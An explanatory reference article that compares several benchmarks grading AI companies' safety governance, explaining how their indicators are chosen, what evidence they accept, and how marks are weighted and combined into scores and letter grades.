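# Benchmarks of AI developers' governance safeguards and the comparability of their disclosures

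## What do these benchmarks measure, and who runs them?

Several research groups grade AI companies on how they manage risk. The practice took hold in 2023, when governments began to collect safety promises from AI companies and researchers began to check on them. Most of the grades concern frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, but some lists also include firms such as Adobe and Midjourney.

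The graders look for governance controls, or safeguards, which are rules, processes, roles or technical protections meant to keep the risks of AI development and use within limits. One example is a capability threshold, which specifies an ability that would make a model severely dangerous and requires the developer to add protection once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assesses this by comparing what attackers with money and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources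 of 2023. Crossing the threshold triggers a stricter standard of protection, which may include tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

Another control is an outside test before release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, runs the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest of the current scorecards. One of its indicators (scored questions) is whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before the public does. The Institute also asks developers about any financial or governance ties to their testers. A third control is a whistleblower channel, through which employees can report a safety concern without fear of retaliation. The Index has separate indicators for whether the whistleblowing policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff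 would feel safe using it.

Evidence about controls comes largely from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and reports its tests, limits and protections. A framework is supposed to bind the developer from one model to the next, while a card covers only one model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give an example of why this difference matters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown dangers in a 2022 research paper. If its framework does not mention the practice, a reader cannot tell whether the company still does it or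 tried it once.

### Promise, practice, disclosure and effect

A developer can promise a control, use it, report it and have it work, but none of these guarantees any of the others. Suppose a company's framework states that outside experts will test each new model. That is a commitment, a public statement by a developer that it will do something. If the company brings the experts in, it has adopted the control, which means the control is in use, whether or not anyone outside knows. If the system card names the testers and describes what they did, that is disclosure, or information about its own practice that a developer makes public or gives to an assessor. The control is effective if the testers would catch a dangerous model. A company could do everything else faithfully and still hire testers who lack the skill or time to do so.

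A company's public statements can overstate or understate its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Undisclosed safeguards are harder to document. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that a company may well protect its model weights or watch for insider threats without disclosing it, for security reasons.

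The main benchmarks sit at different points along this line. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, read only safety frameworks, so they measure written commitments. They state that a developer could earn a good mark for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to be useful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure by companies that develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other products build. A company scores higher by releasing information about, for example, its training data, computing power and usage policies, even if that information is unflattering.

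Wang and colleagues give a company a mark when it has publicly documented doing something it promised the White House in 2023. They accepted only what each company had published itself, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A missing mark therefore means only that they found no sufficient document.

The AI Safety Index covers published policy in its section on safety frameworks, assessments that developers have carried out in its section on risk assessment, and outcomes, including how models perform on safety tests, in its section on current harms. The Institute also surveys developers and uses investigative journalism to learn about some practices that companies have not chosen to publish, but it cannot verify company claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone,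 also covers a mix of actions, plans and published research, and draws on public information.

None of the five benchmarks measures adoption directly, as an auditor with access to a company's records and staff could. They use companies' disclosures as evidence of adoption, or they score companies' promises instead.

### Companies and models

A benchmark of companies also differs from the more familiar benchmark of models, in which researchers give several models the same tasks and compare the responses. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes another model benchmark, which compares how models behave as autonomous agents.

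Such tests give better evidence of whether safeguards work than any policy document does, and each developer faces the same test regardless of what it publishes. But they miss much of governance. An outsider can't learn from questioning a model who could have stopped its release, how the company guards the weights, or what happened to the last employee who complained. Wan and colleagues argue that companies should be measured because they make the decisions that shape the technology.

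The two kinds overlap, since four of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are sets of model tests run by other groups, so part of a company's grade depends on how its models answer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) still advises readers to treat the scores as a benchmark of vendors' governance, not as a certification of how safely any one model performs.

### The main instruments

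| Instrument | Who runs it | Subject | Companies | Indicators | Evidence date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Future of Life Institute, with seven outside experts as graders | Safety practices in six areas, from risk assessment to governance | 9 | 37 | To 3 June 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Wan and colleagues, at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | Public information about how companies build and release models, and what follows | 13 | 100 | Scores final before October 2025 |
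| Assessment of safety frameworks | Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI | Written commitments in safety frameworks | 12 | 65 | Closed before February 2026 |
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford | Public evidence that companies kept their 2023 promises | 16 | 30 | To 31 December 2024 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Actions against extreme risks | 7 | Criteria in 7 categories | 13 July 2025 |

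The documents change quickly, so the dates matter. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, the first a substantial rewrite and the latest from July 2026. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The fourth edition of the AI Safety Index, from Summer 2026, was still the current one on the institute's website at the start of December 2026. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

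Other instruments are narrower in scope. For example, the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

Each group chose its companies by a different rule. The Future of Life Institute started from a public ranking of model capability and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Wang and colleagues took every company that signed the White House commitments, which brought in Apple, Palantir and Salesforce. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. By this reference's own count from the published lists, only Anthropic, Google (or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Meta and OpenAI appear in all five benchmarks.

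Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies that had promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework and then did so. Oddly, this rule excludes companies that failed to keep the promise. Mistral, for example, has no score because it had published no framework by the time of the study.

The benchmarks are also not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators on safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, which borrowed its method from the index. Agreement between two of these benchmarks may therefore reflect a shared judgement about what matters rather than independent confirmation of it.

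The graders have their own interests, which they mostly declare. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it later scored. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the Transparency Index team had finalized its scores, and Bommasani then reviewed his contributions. One indicator in the AI Safety Index records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A developer could reasonably regard that as a policy position rather than a safeguard.

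### Where company scoring came from

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme on privacy and free expression online, has scored technology companies on their public policies since 2015, before the current interest in AI began.

In AI, these benchmarks began in the autumn of 2023. On 27 October, just before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Fifteen researchers then scored the policies against the practices. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) reported that no company met more than 82 per cent of the practices. One of the fifteen, Stein-Perlman, later built AI Lab Watch, which he relaunched with new content in May 2025. In *New scorecard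 evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information and did not "feel great about the numbers".

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index also appeared in October 2023. It assessed ten developers on 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) recounts that one of these was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays the people who prepare its data. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, then asked companies to submit reports for the next one.

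Meanwhile, governments obtained commitments that benchmarks could check companies against. Seven companies agreed to the White House's eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, but the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. A few already had one, including Anthropic, whose framework dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the first version tied required protections to levels of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, which gave SaferAI enough comparable documents to score side by side. SaferAI's 2024 ratings had drawn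 on every kind of public document.

### Who uses the scores

Wan and colleagues write that lawmakers drew on the 2023 Transparency Index for the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Outside analysis of what these frameworks commit companies to do can help the regulators who receive them.

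Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use assessments like theirs to judge exposure to AI risks, and that business customers could use them to judge what liabilities they might take on with a supplier's model. That is plausible, but Stelling and colleagues do not document investors or customers acting on a score.

Journalists use these benchmarks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's ratings the day after their release. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the AI Safety Index in reporting that developers had weakened their earlier promises to pause.

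The best evidence of the benchmarks' influence concerns developers. During the 2024 round of the Transparency Index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes to produce their reports. These findings come from the team that runs the index, and they show a change in disclosure but not necessarily in practice. Cooperation is voluntary. In 2025, seven of the 13 companies wrote their own transparency reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the other six, including Anthropic, whose reports the researchers had to prepare. Five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, did not.

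## How is a safeguard turned into a question that can be scored?

Before scoring any company, a benchmark's designers write the indicators and decide what evidence can earn a mark. A company can gain marks only for practices the indicators cover, and only if evidence of them appears in a source the designers accept.

### Where the questions come from

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had kept particular promises, so they took their 30 indicators word for word from the eight White House commitments, splitting each commitment into between two and seven yes-or-no questions. The commitment on testing, for example, became three: whether the company attacks its own models to find faults (red-teaming), whether it brings in outsiders to do the same, and whether the testing covers every risk that the commitment lists. A signatory can hardly object to these questions, since it agreed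 to the wording.

However, the wording doesn't define what counts as a yes. The White House set out the commitments in a three-page document that gave no conditions for fulfilling them. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own criteria for each indicator, and refined them when they disagreed during scoring. Some of these criteria are stricter than the pledge. For example, Stability AI mentioned red-teaming in the model card for its image generator, but it got no mark for internal red-teaming because it hadn't distinguished its own testing from outsiders'.

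Because the study borrowed the pledge's wording, it also has one of the pledge's weaknesses. All 16 companies signed essentially the same text, although some barely develop models and half produce no audio or images. Anthropic automatically received all four marks for labelling AI-generated media because it had no model that produced such media.

Stelling and colleagues derived their 65 criteria from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which combines established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice in AI. Campos and two of his co-authors on the framework also worked on the SaferAI assessment, so the assessors were partly applying their own standard.

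The framework centres on a chain of reasoning that a company should be able to write down. The company first states its risk tolerance, the most harm it is willing to accept. It can't measure that harm before release, so it picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a certain score on a test of hacking skill. It then names the level of protection that must be in place once a model reaches that score, and explains why this protection keeps the risk within the tolerance. If the protection isn't ready, the company pauses.

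Each link in this chain has a short checklist of criteria. Three of them cover how a company expresses its risk tolerance. A company can meet the first by describing an unacceptable scenario in words. The second also requires a probability, and the third requires numbers for both severity and probability, such as a chance below 1 per cent of causing more than $500 million in economic damage in a year.

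Stelling and colleagues chose this standard, which they call aspirational, because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries. As a result, many criteria describe things that no AI company does yet, and a low score shows how far a company is from an ideal that nobody has tested on frontier AI. Those older industries developed their methods over decades, largely by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that AI may need methods that don't exist yet.

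Wan and colleagues organised the Transparency Index's 100 indicators around the AI supply chain. Of these, 34 concern inputs such as training data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including its capabilities, risks and protections. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its usage rules. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

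Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine of the questions shared by the 2023 and 2024 editions unchanged. It modified, split or merged others to make 36 more, and added 55 new ones. One aim of the changes was to make sure that the disclosures were useful. Under the old rules, a company could earn a mark for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities that it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

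Other changes made the questions easier to answer. Wan and colleagues now ask for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. They also generally give a mark to a company that lacks a figure, such as the energy used to train a model, if it says so and names the supplier that has the figure. Both changes came partly from talks with the companies, which gave the companies some influence over their own test.

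The index is broad because it covers the supply chain, but many of its indicators, such as those for water use and the cost of building the model, have little to do with safeguards. It has one indicator for whistleblower protection, compared with three in the AI Safety Index, and a company can satisfy that indicator by disclosing a policy.

The Future of Life Institute relied on judgement to select the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index. They fall into six domains:

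| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Controlled trials of how far a model helps people cause harm |
| Current harms | 9 | Protection of users' privacy |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy |
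| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to a model |

Most of the domains overlap with existing codes, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The leading governance frameworks don't explicitly include existential safety, but the Institute added it because prominent researchers consider planning for existential risks urgent. Selecting indicators by judgement also lets the Institute react to events. In 2026 it added two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models.

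This freedom means that the list reflects the Institute's priorities, and no pledge or industry standard can settle a dispute about it. One indicator even gives credit for answering the Institute's own survey. Some of the questions are also very broad. The four on safety frameworks correspond to the four dimensions under which SaferAI groups its 65 criteria, so for each question a reviewer must make one judgement where SaferAI makes at least nine, and in one case 21.

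### One pledge, four questions

The seventh White House commitment shows how much interpretation goes into an indicator, even one that repeats a pledge word for word. Its title concerns research on societal risks, including harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. In a single sentence, companies then commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues turned this into four questions:

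| Question | What earns a yes |
|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety teams? | It names such a team and documents that the team has enough resources and authority to address risks |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | It produces research or research tools for building safeguards and testing safety |
| Does it take steps to advance privacy? | It works to reduce privacy risks in the text its models generate or in the user data it stores |
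| Does it take steps to protect children? | It works with child-protection groups against sexual abuse material and makes its AI harder to misuse |

Some parts of the pledge have no question of their own. One is managing the risks of AI, presumably because almost anything could count as doing so. Another is bias, although the commitment's title mentions it. Adobe got no credit for its published research on fairness in AI because Wang and colleagues did not consider it safety research.

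The first question is the hardest to judge. A team's power depends on its relations with the rest of the company, including whether it can delay a launch and whether it has enough staff to do its checks. Outsiders rarely see any of this. The criterion replaces "empower" with "sufficient resources and authority", which helps a little, but it doesn't set a minimum budget or number of staff, or specify which decisions the team must be able to block. A company may also give the same work to a group with another name.

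The scoring drew fine distinctions. Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection passed. They had built trust and safety assessments into their launch preparations and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe, Scale AI and Anthropic were among those that failed. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its actions, Scale AI had set up a laboratory for safety, evaluations and alignment, and Anthropic had declared that speeding up safety work was a goal of the whole company. These statements show that a company cares about safety or has people working on it, but not what those people are allowed to do. Some of the companies that failed may still have given such a team real authority without disclosing it.

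Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with the child-protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though it encrypts messages in a way that hides child abuse from detection. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but a yes means only that the company did something in the spirit of the commitment. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general are meaningful, and they recommend that future ones specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

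### What counts as evidence

SaferAI has the strictest rule, which is to read only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for this. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a system card or research paper may describe what a company did once. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, so they could gain marks through volume alone. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

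This rule makes the comparison of documents fairer but reveals less about the companies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework, and overrate one that makes detailed commitments but neglects them. The rule also leaves some choices about sources. Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, but the assessors stayed with the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive.

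Wang and colleagues accept a wider range of documents, from blog posts to technical reports, as long as the company released them. They argue that this is fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company could fulfil any of the other seven privately and still score nothing on it. Some companies may not have been free to publish their evidence, for example if it concerned information they had shared with a government.

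Wang and colleagues first gathered the main documents for each company by hand. Then, for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they used Perplexity, an AI search service, to ask what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They checked the linked documents for relevance and compiled the sources from both searches. The start date was about six months before the first companies signed, so the search could find things that a company was already doing when it made the promise. It could also miss evidence, since companies take down old documents or bury them deep in their websites.

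Wang and colleagues accepted companies' documents as evidence but drew their own conclusions from them. For example, Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws because it runs a bug bounty, which pays people for finding them. The researchers gave Salesforce no mark because it had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues ask companies to write their own reports. The seven companies that agreed to do so for the 2025 edition had four to six weeks to answer all 100 indicators. A company that writes its own report can consult staff across its departments and release information that was not public before. But companies can refuse. According to Stanford CRFM, 30 per cent of the companies that the team contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74 per cent the year before. One company declined, saying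 it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

The team compiled the other six reports from official sources, such as company websites, model cards and filings with regulators. It excluded accounts from the media and other third parties because they might be biased and the company might never have confirmed them. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same official sources in parallel, with up to ten queries for each indicator. Anthropic was one of the six companies, but the researchers assigned all the scores themselves.

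On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It did best on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the facts are scattered across many pages. It did worst on training data and other inputs, perhaps because this requires a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant material that the researchers often needed expert knowledge to recognize.

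All 13 companies could respond to their draft scores. On average they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 19 indicators, and the final scores were almost ten points higher than the drafts. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that the scores depend heavily on the effort a company puts in. But companies that are already more open may also be more willing to write a report.

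The Future of Life Institute uses the widest range of sources, combining public documents with model tests, press reports and a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. The survey and press reports fill gaps in what companies publish, so the Institute can compare a company's conduct with its policies, which Wang and colleagues' rules largely prevent. For instance, the Institute reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

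The Institute also gives its reviewers a description of Chinese regulation for each domain. Without it, they might judge Chinese companies by the norms of the US and Europe, where companies are expected to regulate themselves and publish documents about how they do so.

Using so many sources means that companies are no longer judged on the same evidence. The reviewers had survey answers from only five of the nine companies. Journalists probably don't investigate all nine equally, and a company that attracts little press attention may look better as a result.

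### Four ways to ask about model weights

These choices lead the four groups to ask about the same safeguard in very different ways. One example is the protection of model weights, which matters to all four because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage rules.

Wang and colleagues ask three questions based on the pledge. Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment? Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? Does it limit access to staff who need the weights for their jobs? For the first and third questions, the evidence must concern the weights specifically, so general cybersecurity and restrictions on access to data or code don't count. Anthropic failed the third question because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically indicate that they restricted access to the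 weights.

Stelling and colleagues focus on the security a company has promised to have when its models become more dangerous, more than on the security it has now. They ask whether each danger threshold in the company's framework comes with a required level of security, first in words and then in measurable terms. Further criteria cover whether the company has defined the measures needed to reach that level, whether it has shown in advance that they would be enough, and whether outsiders will verify this, for example through a security audit. Planned measures can earn marks as well as existing ones. A company could therefore score well with a detailed plan it has yet to carry out, and a company with excellent security would get no marks for it if its framework didn't mention it.

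Wan and colleagues use a single indicator, new in 2025, to score whether a developer discloses its measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights. It does not assess whether those measures could stop a capable thief. The indicator also fits some companies poorly, because five of the 13 flagship models in the index have openly released weights, leaving nothing to steal after release.

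The Future of Life Institute considers spending on weight security a critical practice but does not score it, because companies disclose it so rarely that the Institute sees no way to assess it. It looks instead at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks, including whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, which is a separate question from whether someone could steal the model. Weight security still counts indirectly, because the Index's indicator on risk treatment, adapted from SaferAI, includes measures to contain a model. If neither disclosed its spending, a developer that spent heavily on guarding its weights would gain nothing in the Index over one that spent almost nothing.

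## How do individual marks become a company's grade?

Graders mark a company on each indicator, then combine the marks into one result. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34 per cent, Wang and colleagues gave it 80 per cent, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a C+. These results differ partly because the three benchmarks examine different things, and partly because they use different scales and combine marks differently.

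### Counting yes-or-no marks

The simplest method is to award one mark or none for each indicator and add up the marks. Wan and colleagues do this for the Transparency Index, so a company's score out of 100 is the number of indicators it satisfies. Wang and colleagues express the total as a percentage, so OpenAI, which satisfied 25 of their 30 indicators, scored 83.3 per cent.

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no marks because a single threshold leaves scorers less room for personal judgement. They accept that this can lose valuable information. A company whose documents fall just short of the standard gets the same zero as a company about which the researchers found nothing. However, readers can combine many yes-or-no marks into a finer scale, and Wang and colleagues released all 480 marks with their justifications.

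When every indicator counts equally, topics with more indicators contribute more to the grade. Wang and colleagues use seven indicators for the commitment on public reporting and two for the commitment on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, so public reporting makes up 23 per cent of the total and rewards less than 7 per cent. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85.0 per cent, by this reference's calculation. The change is small because OpenAI's five missing marks are spread over four commitments. But a company that failed both indicators on rewards would lose 12.5 points instead of 6.7.

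Questions that don't apply to a company also make its grade harder to calculate. Anthropic's 80 per cent represents 24 marks out of 30, including four it received automatically for labelling media, which its models did not produce. Leaving those four questions out would give 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. Neither method is obviously right, but automatic marks give a company credit for something it didn't have to do.

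### SaferAI's seven levels

Stelling and colleagues give partial credit. They mark each of their 65 criteria at one of seven levels:

| Mark | How the framework treats the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
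| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The levels are closer together at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to tell a missing practice from a barely present one than to tell two middling ones apart. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can reach the same goal in two ways, and the assessors use the higher of the two marks. For example, a company with weak internal evaluations can earn full marks by commissioning strong ones from outsiders.

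An older version of SaferAI's ratings graded companies out of five, with a grade above 4 indicating strong risk management. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing that version, every company was far below that threshold.

To get from marks to a score, Stelling and colleagues take a weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₅x₆₅

Here x₁ is the company's mark on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's share of the total. The 65 weights add up to 1. The yes-or-no benchmarks use the same formula, but every x is 0 or 1 and all the weights are equal (1/100 in the Transparency Index and 1/30 in the White House study).

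SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) a quarter of the total grade. It divides each quarter among groups of criteria, then divides each group's share again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists criteria and weights with the same structure as SaferAI's. Known risks receive 40 per cent of the risk identification dimension, and half of that depends on whether the company covers the risks described in the literature. This criterion therefore counts for 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5 per cent of the total. The expertise of outside testers who search for unknown risks counts for 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33, or about 0.5 per cent. By this reference's calculation, the same improvement in a company's mark raises the total about ten times as much on the first criterion as on the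 second.

The last step is easy to check because the dimensions have equal weights. Anthropic scored 26 per cent for risk identification, 21 for risk analysis and evaluation, 41 for risk treatment and 49 for risk governance:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25

Stelling and colleagues report this as 34 per cent. The figure is an average of judgements about how fully a document covers a list of practices. It doesn't mean that Anthropic has 34 per cent of the safeguards it needs, or that its framework removes 34 per cent of the risk.

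Averaging also treats the levels as if they were measured quantities. If their weights are equal, two criteria at 50 per cent contribute the same as one at 100 and one at zero. This assumes that a half-developed safeguard is half as effective as a complete one, which nobody has shown.

It also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which fits poorly with the reasoning behind SaferAI's criteria. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that hasn't defined how much risk it will accept may be unable to show that its protections are adequate. If so, the weakest part of a framework limits the value of the rest, and the lowest mark might describe the framework better than an average. Anthropic would then score 21 per cent, its mark for risk analysis and evaluation. But the lowest mark wouldn't reflect improvements in other areas, so it would be a poor guide to progress.

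### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best mark any real company earned on each criterion. In the same notation:

C = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆₅m₆₅

Here m₁ is the highest mark any of the twelve companies earned on the first criterion. With the weights unchanged, the ceiling came to 54 per cent.

The peer ceiling of 54 per cent is well above the best real score because different companies lead on different criteria. Suppose a benchmark had two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80 and 0 while another scored 0 and 80. Each company would average 40, but the peer ceiling would be 80. In SaferAI's results, a company that matched the best score in each of the four dimensions would score only 37.5 per cent, by this reference's calculation. Most of the gap between the best real score and 54 per cent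 therefore comes from companies leading on different criteria within the same dimension.

Stelling and colleagues use the ceiling as evidence that companies could score higher under present conditions, since at least one company has already written each provision it includes. This is good evidence against a company's claim that a particular commitment is impractical, but weaker evidence that one company could adopt all the provisions together, because they come from companies with different sizes and products. The ceiling also tends to be too high, because a mark that is too generous is more likely to be the highest of the twelve on its criterion and so enter the calculation. Adding another company to the study can only raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

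### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on seven experts, rather than a formula, to grade companies. It sends them evidence on each indicator, and they give each company a letter grade for a whole domain, such as risk assessment or governance. They don't have to mark the individual indicators, and they can weight them as they see fit. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail, or all could pass. The experts also see how the indicators relate to the EU's code of practice and to US state laws, but only as background.

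The Institute converts the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores:

G = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) ÷ 6

Finally, the Institute converts the result back into a letter. It doesn't say how it treats a score between two letters, but the published results imply that it rounds down. The last column below shows this reference's calculation of the grades if the Institute rounded to the nearest letter instead.

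| Company | Score | Published grade | Next grade up | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- at 2.7 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ at 2.3 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ at 2.3 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- at 1.7 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D at 1.0 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D at 1.0 | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- at 0.7 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- at 0.7 | D- |
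| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- at 0.7 | F |

Six of the nine companies would move up a grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, just short of a B-, and xAI's 0.65 is an F, just short of a D-. The Institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C on the scorecard but as a C+ in the accompanying text.

The domain grades fit the same rule. Anthropic's six published domain letters, converted to numbers, average 2.55, which is below its overall score of 2.66. By this reference's calculations, the average is below the overall score for all nine companies, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. One would expect this if the Institute rounds each domain score down to a letter for display but calculates the overall score from the unrounded numbers.

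One reviewer can decide a company's letter grade when its score is close to a grade boundary. Suppose three reviewers graded a domain and one raised Anthropic's grade from a C to a B. The domain score would rise by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06, enough for a B-. The same change would lift xAI out of an F. The numerical scores are therefore a better basis for comparison than the letters, which make a gap of 0.05 look like a difference in kind. An F also covers an unusually wide range, from 0 to just under 0.7, while the other letters are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. Mistral and xAI both failed, but xAI's score was almost twice Mistral's.

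The six domains count equally, so an indicator has more influence in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would count for 4.2 per cent of the overall grade (1/6 × 1/4), and each of the ten on information sharing for 1.7 per cent (1/6 × 1/10). A company's strategy for controlling highly capable AI would then count two and a half times as much as its participation in the Institute's survey.

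Weighting the domains equally probably helps in this case. Half of the information-sharing indicators record whether a company joined or endorsed something, and if all 37 indicators counted equally, information sharing would make up 27 per cent of the grade instead of 17. The number of indicators in a domain is also a poor measure of its importance, since the Institute chose indicators partly based on where it could find meaningful differences between companies. But equal weights imply that publishing information matters as much as preparing for extreme risks, and readers may well disagree.

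### How often do scorers agree?

If two people read the same evidence and give different marks, a company's score depends partly on who marked it. Both yes-or-no benchmarks tested for this by having two researchers independently score every indicator for every company. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 company-indicator pairs, up from about 85 per cent in each of the two earlier editions. The scorers discussed the other 138 pairs until they agreed. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 363 of 480 pairs, or 75.6 per cent, and that all the authors discussed the rest.

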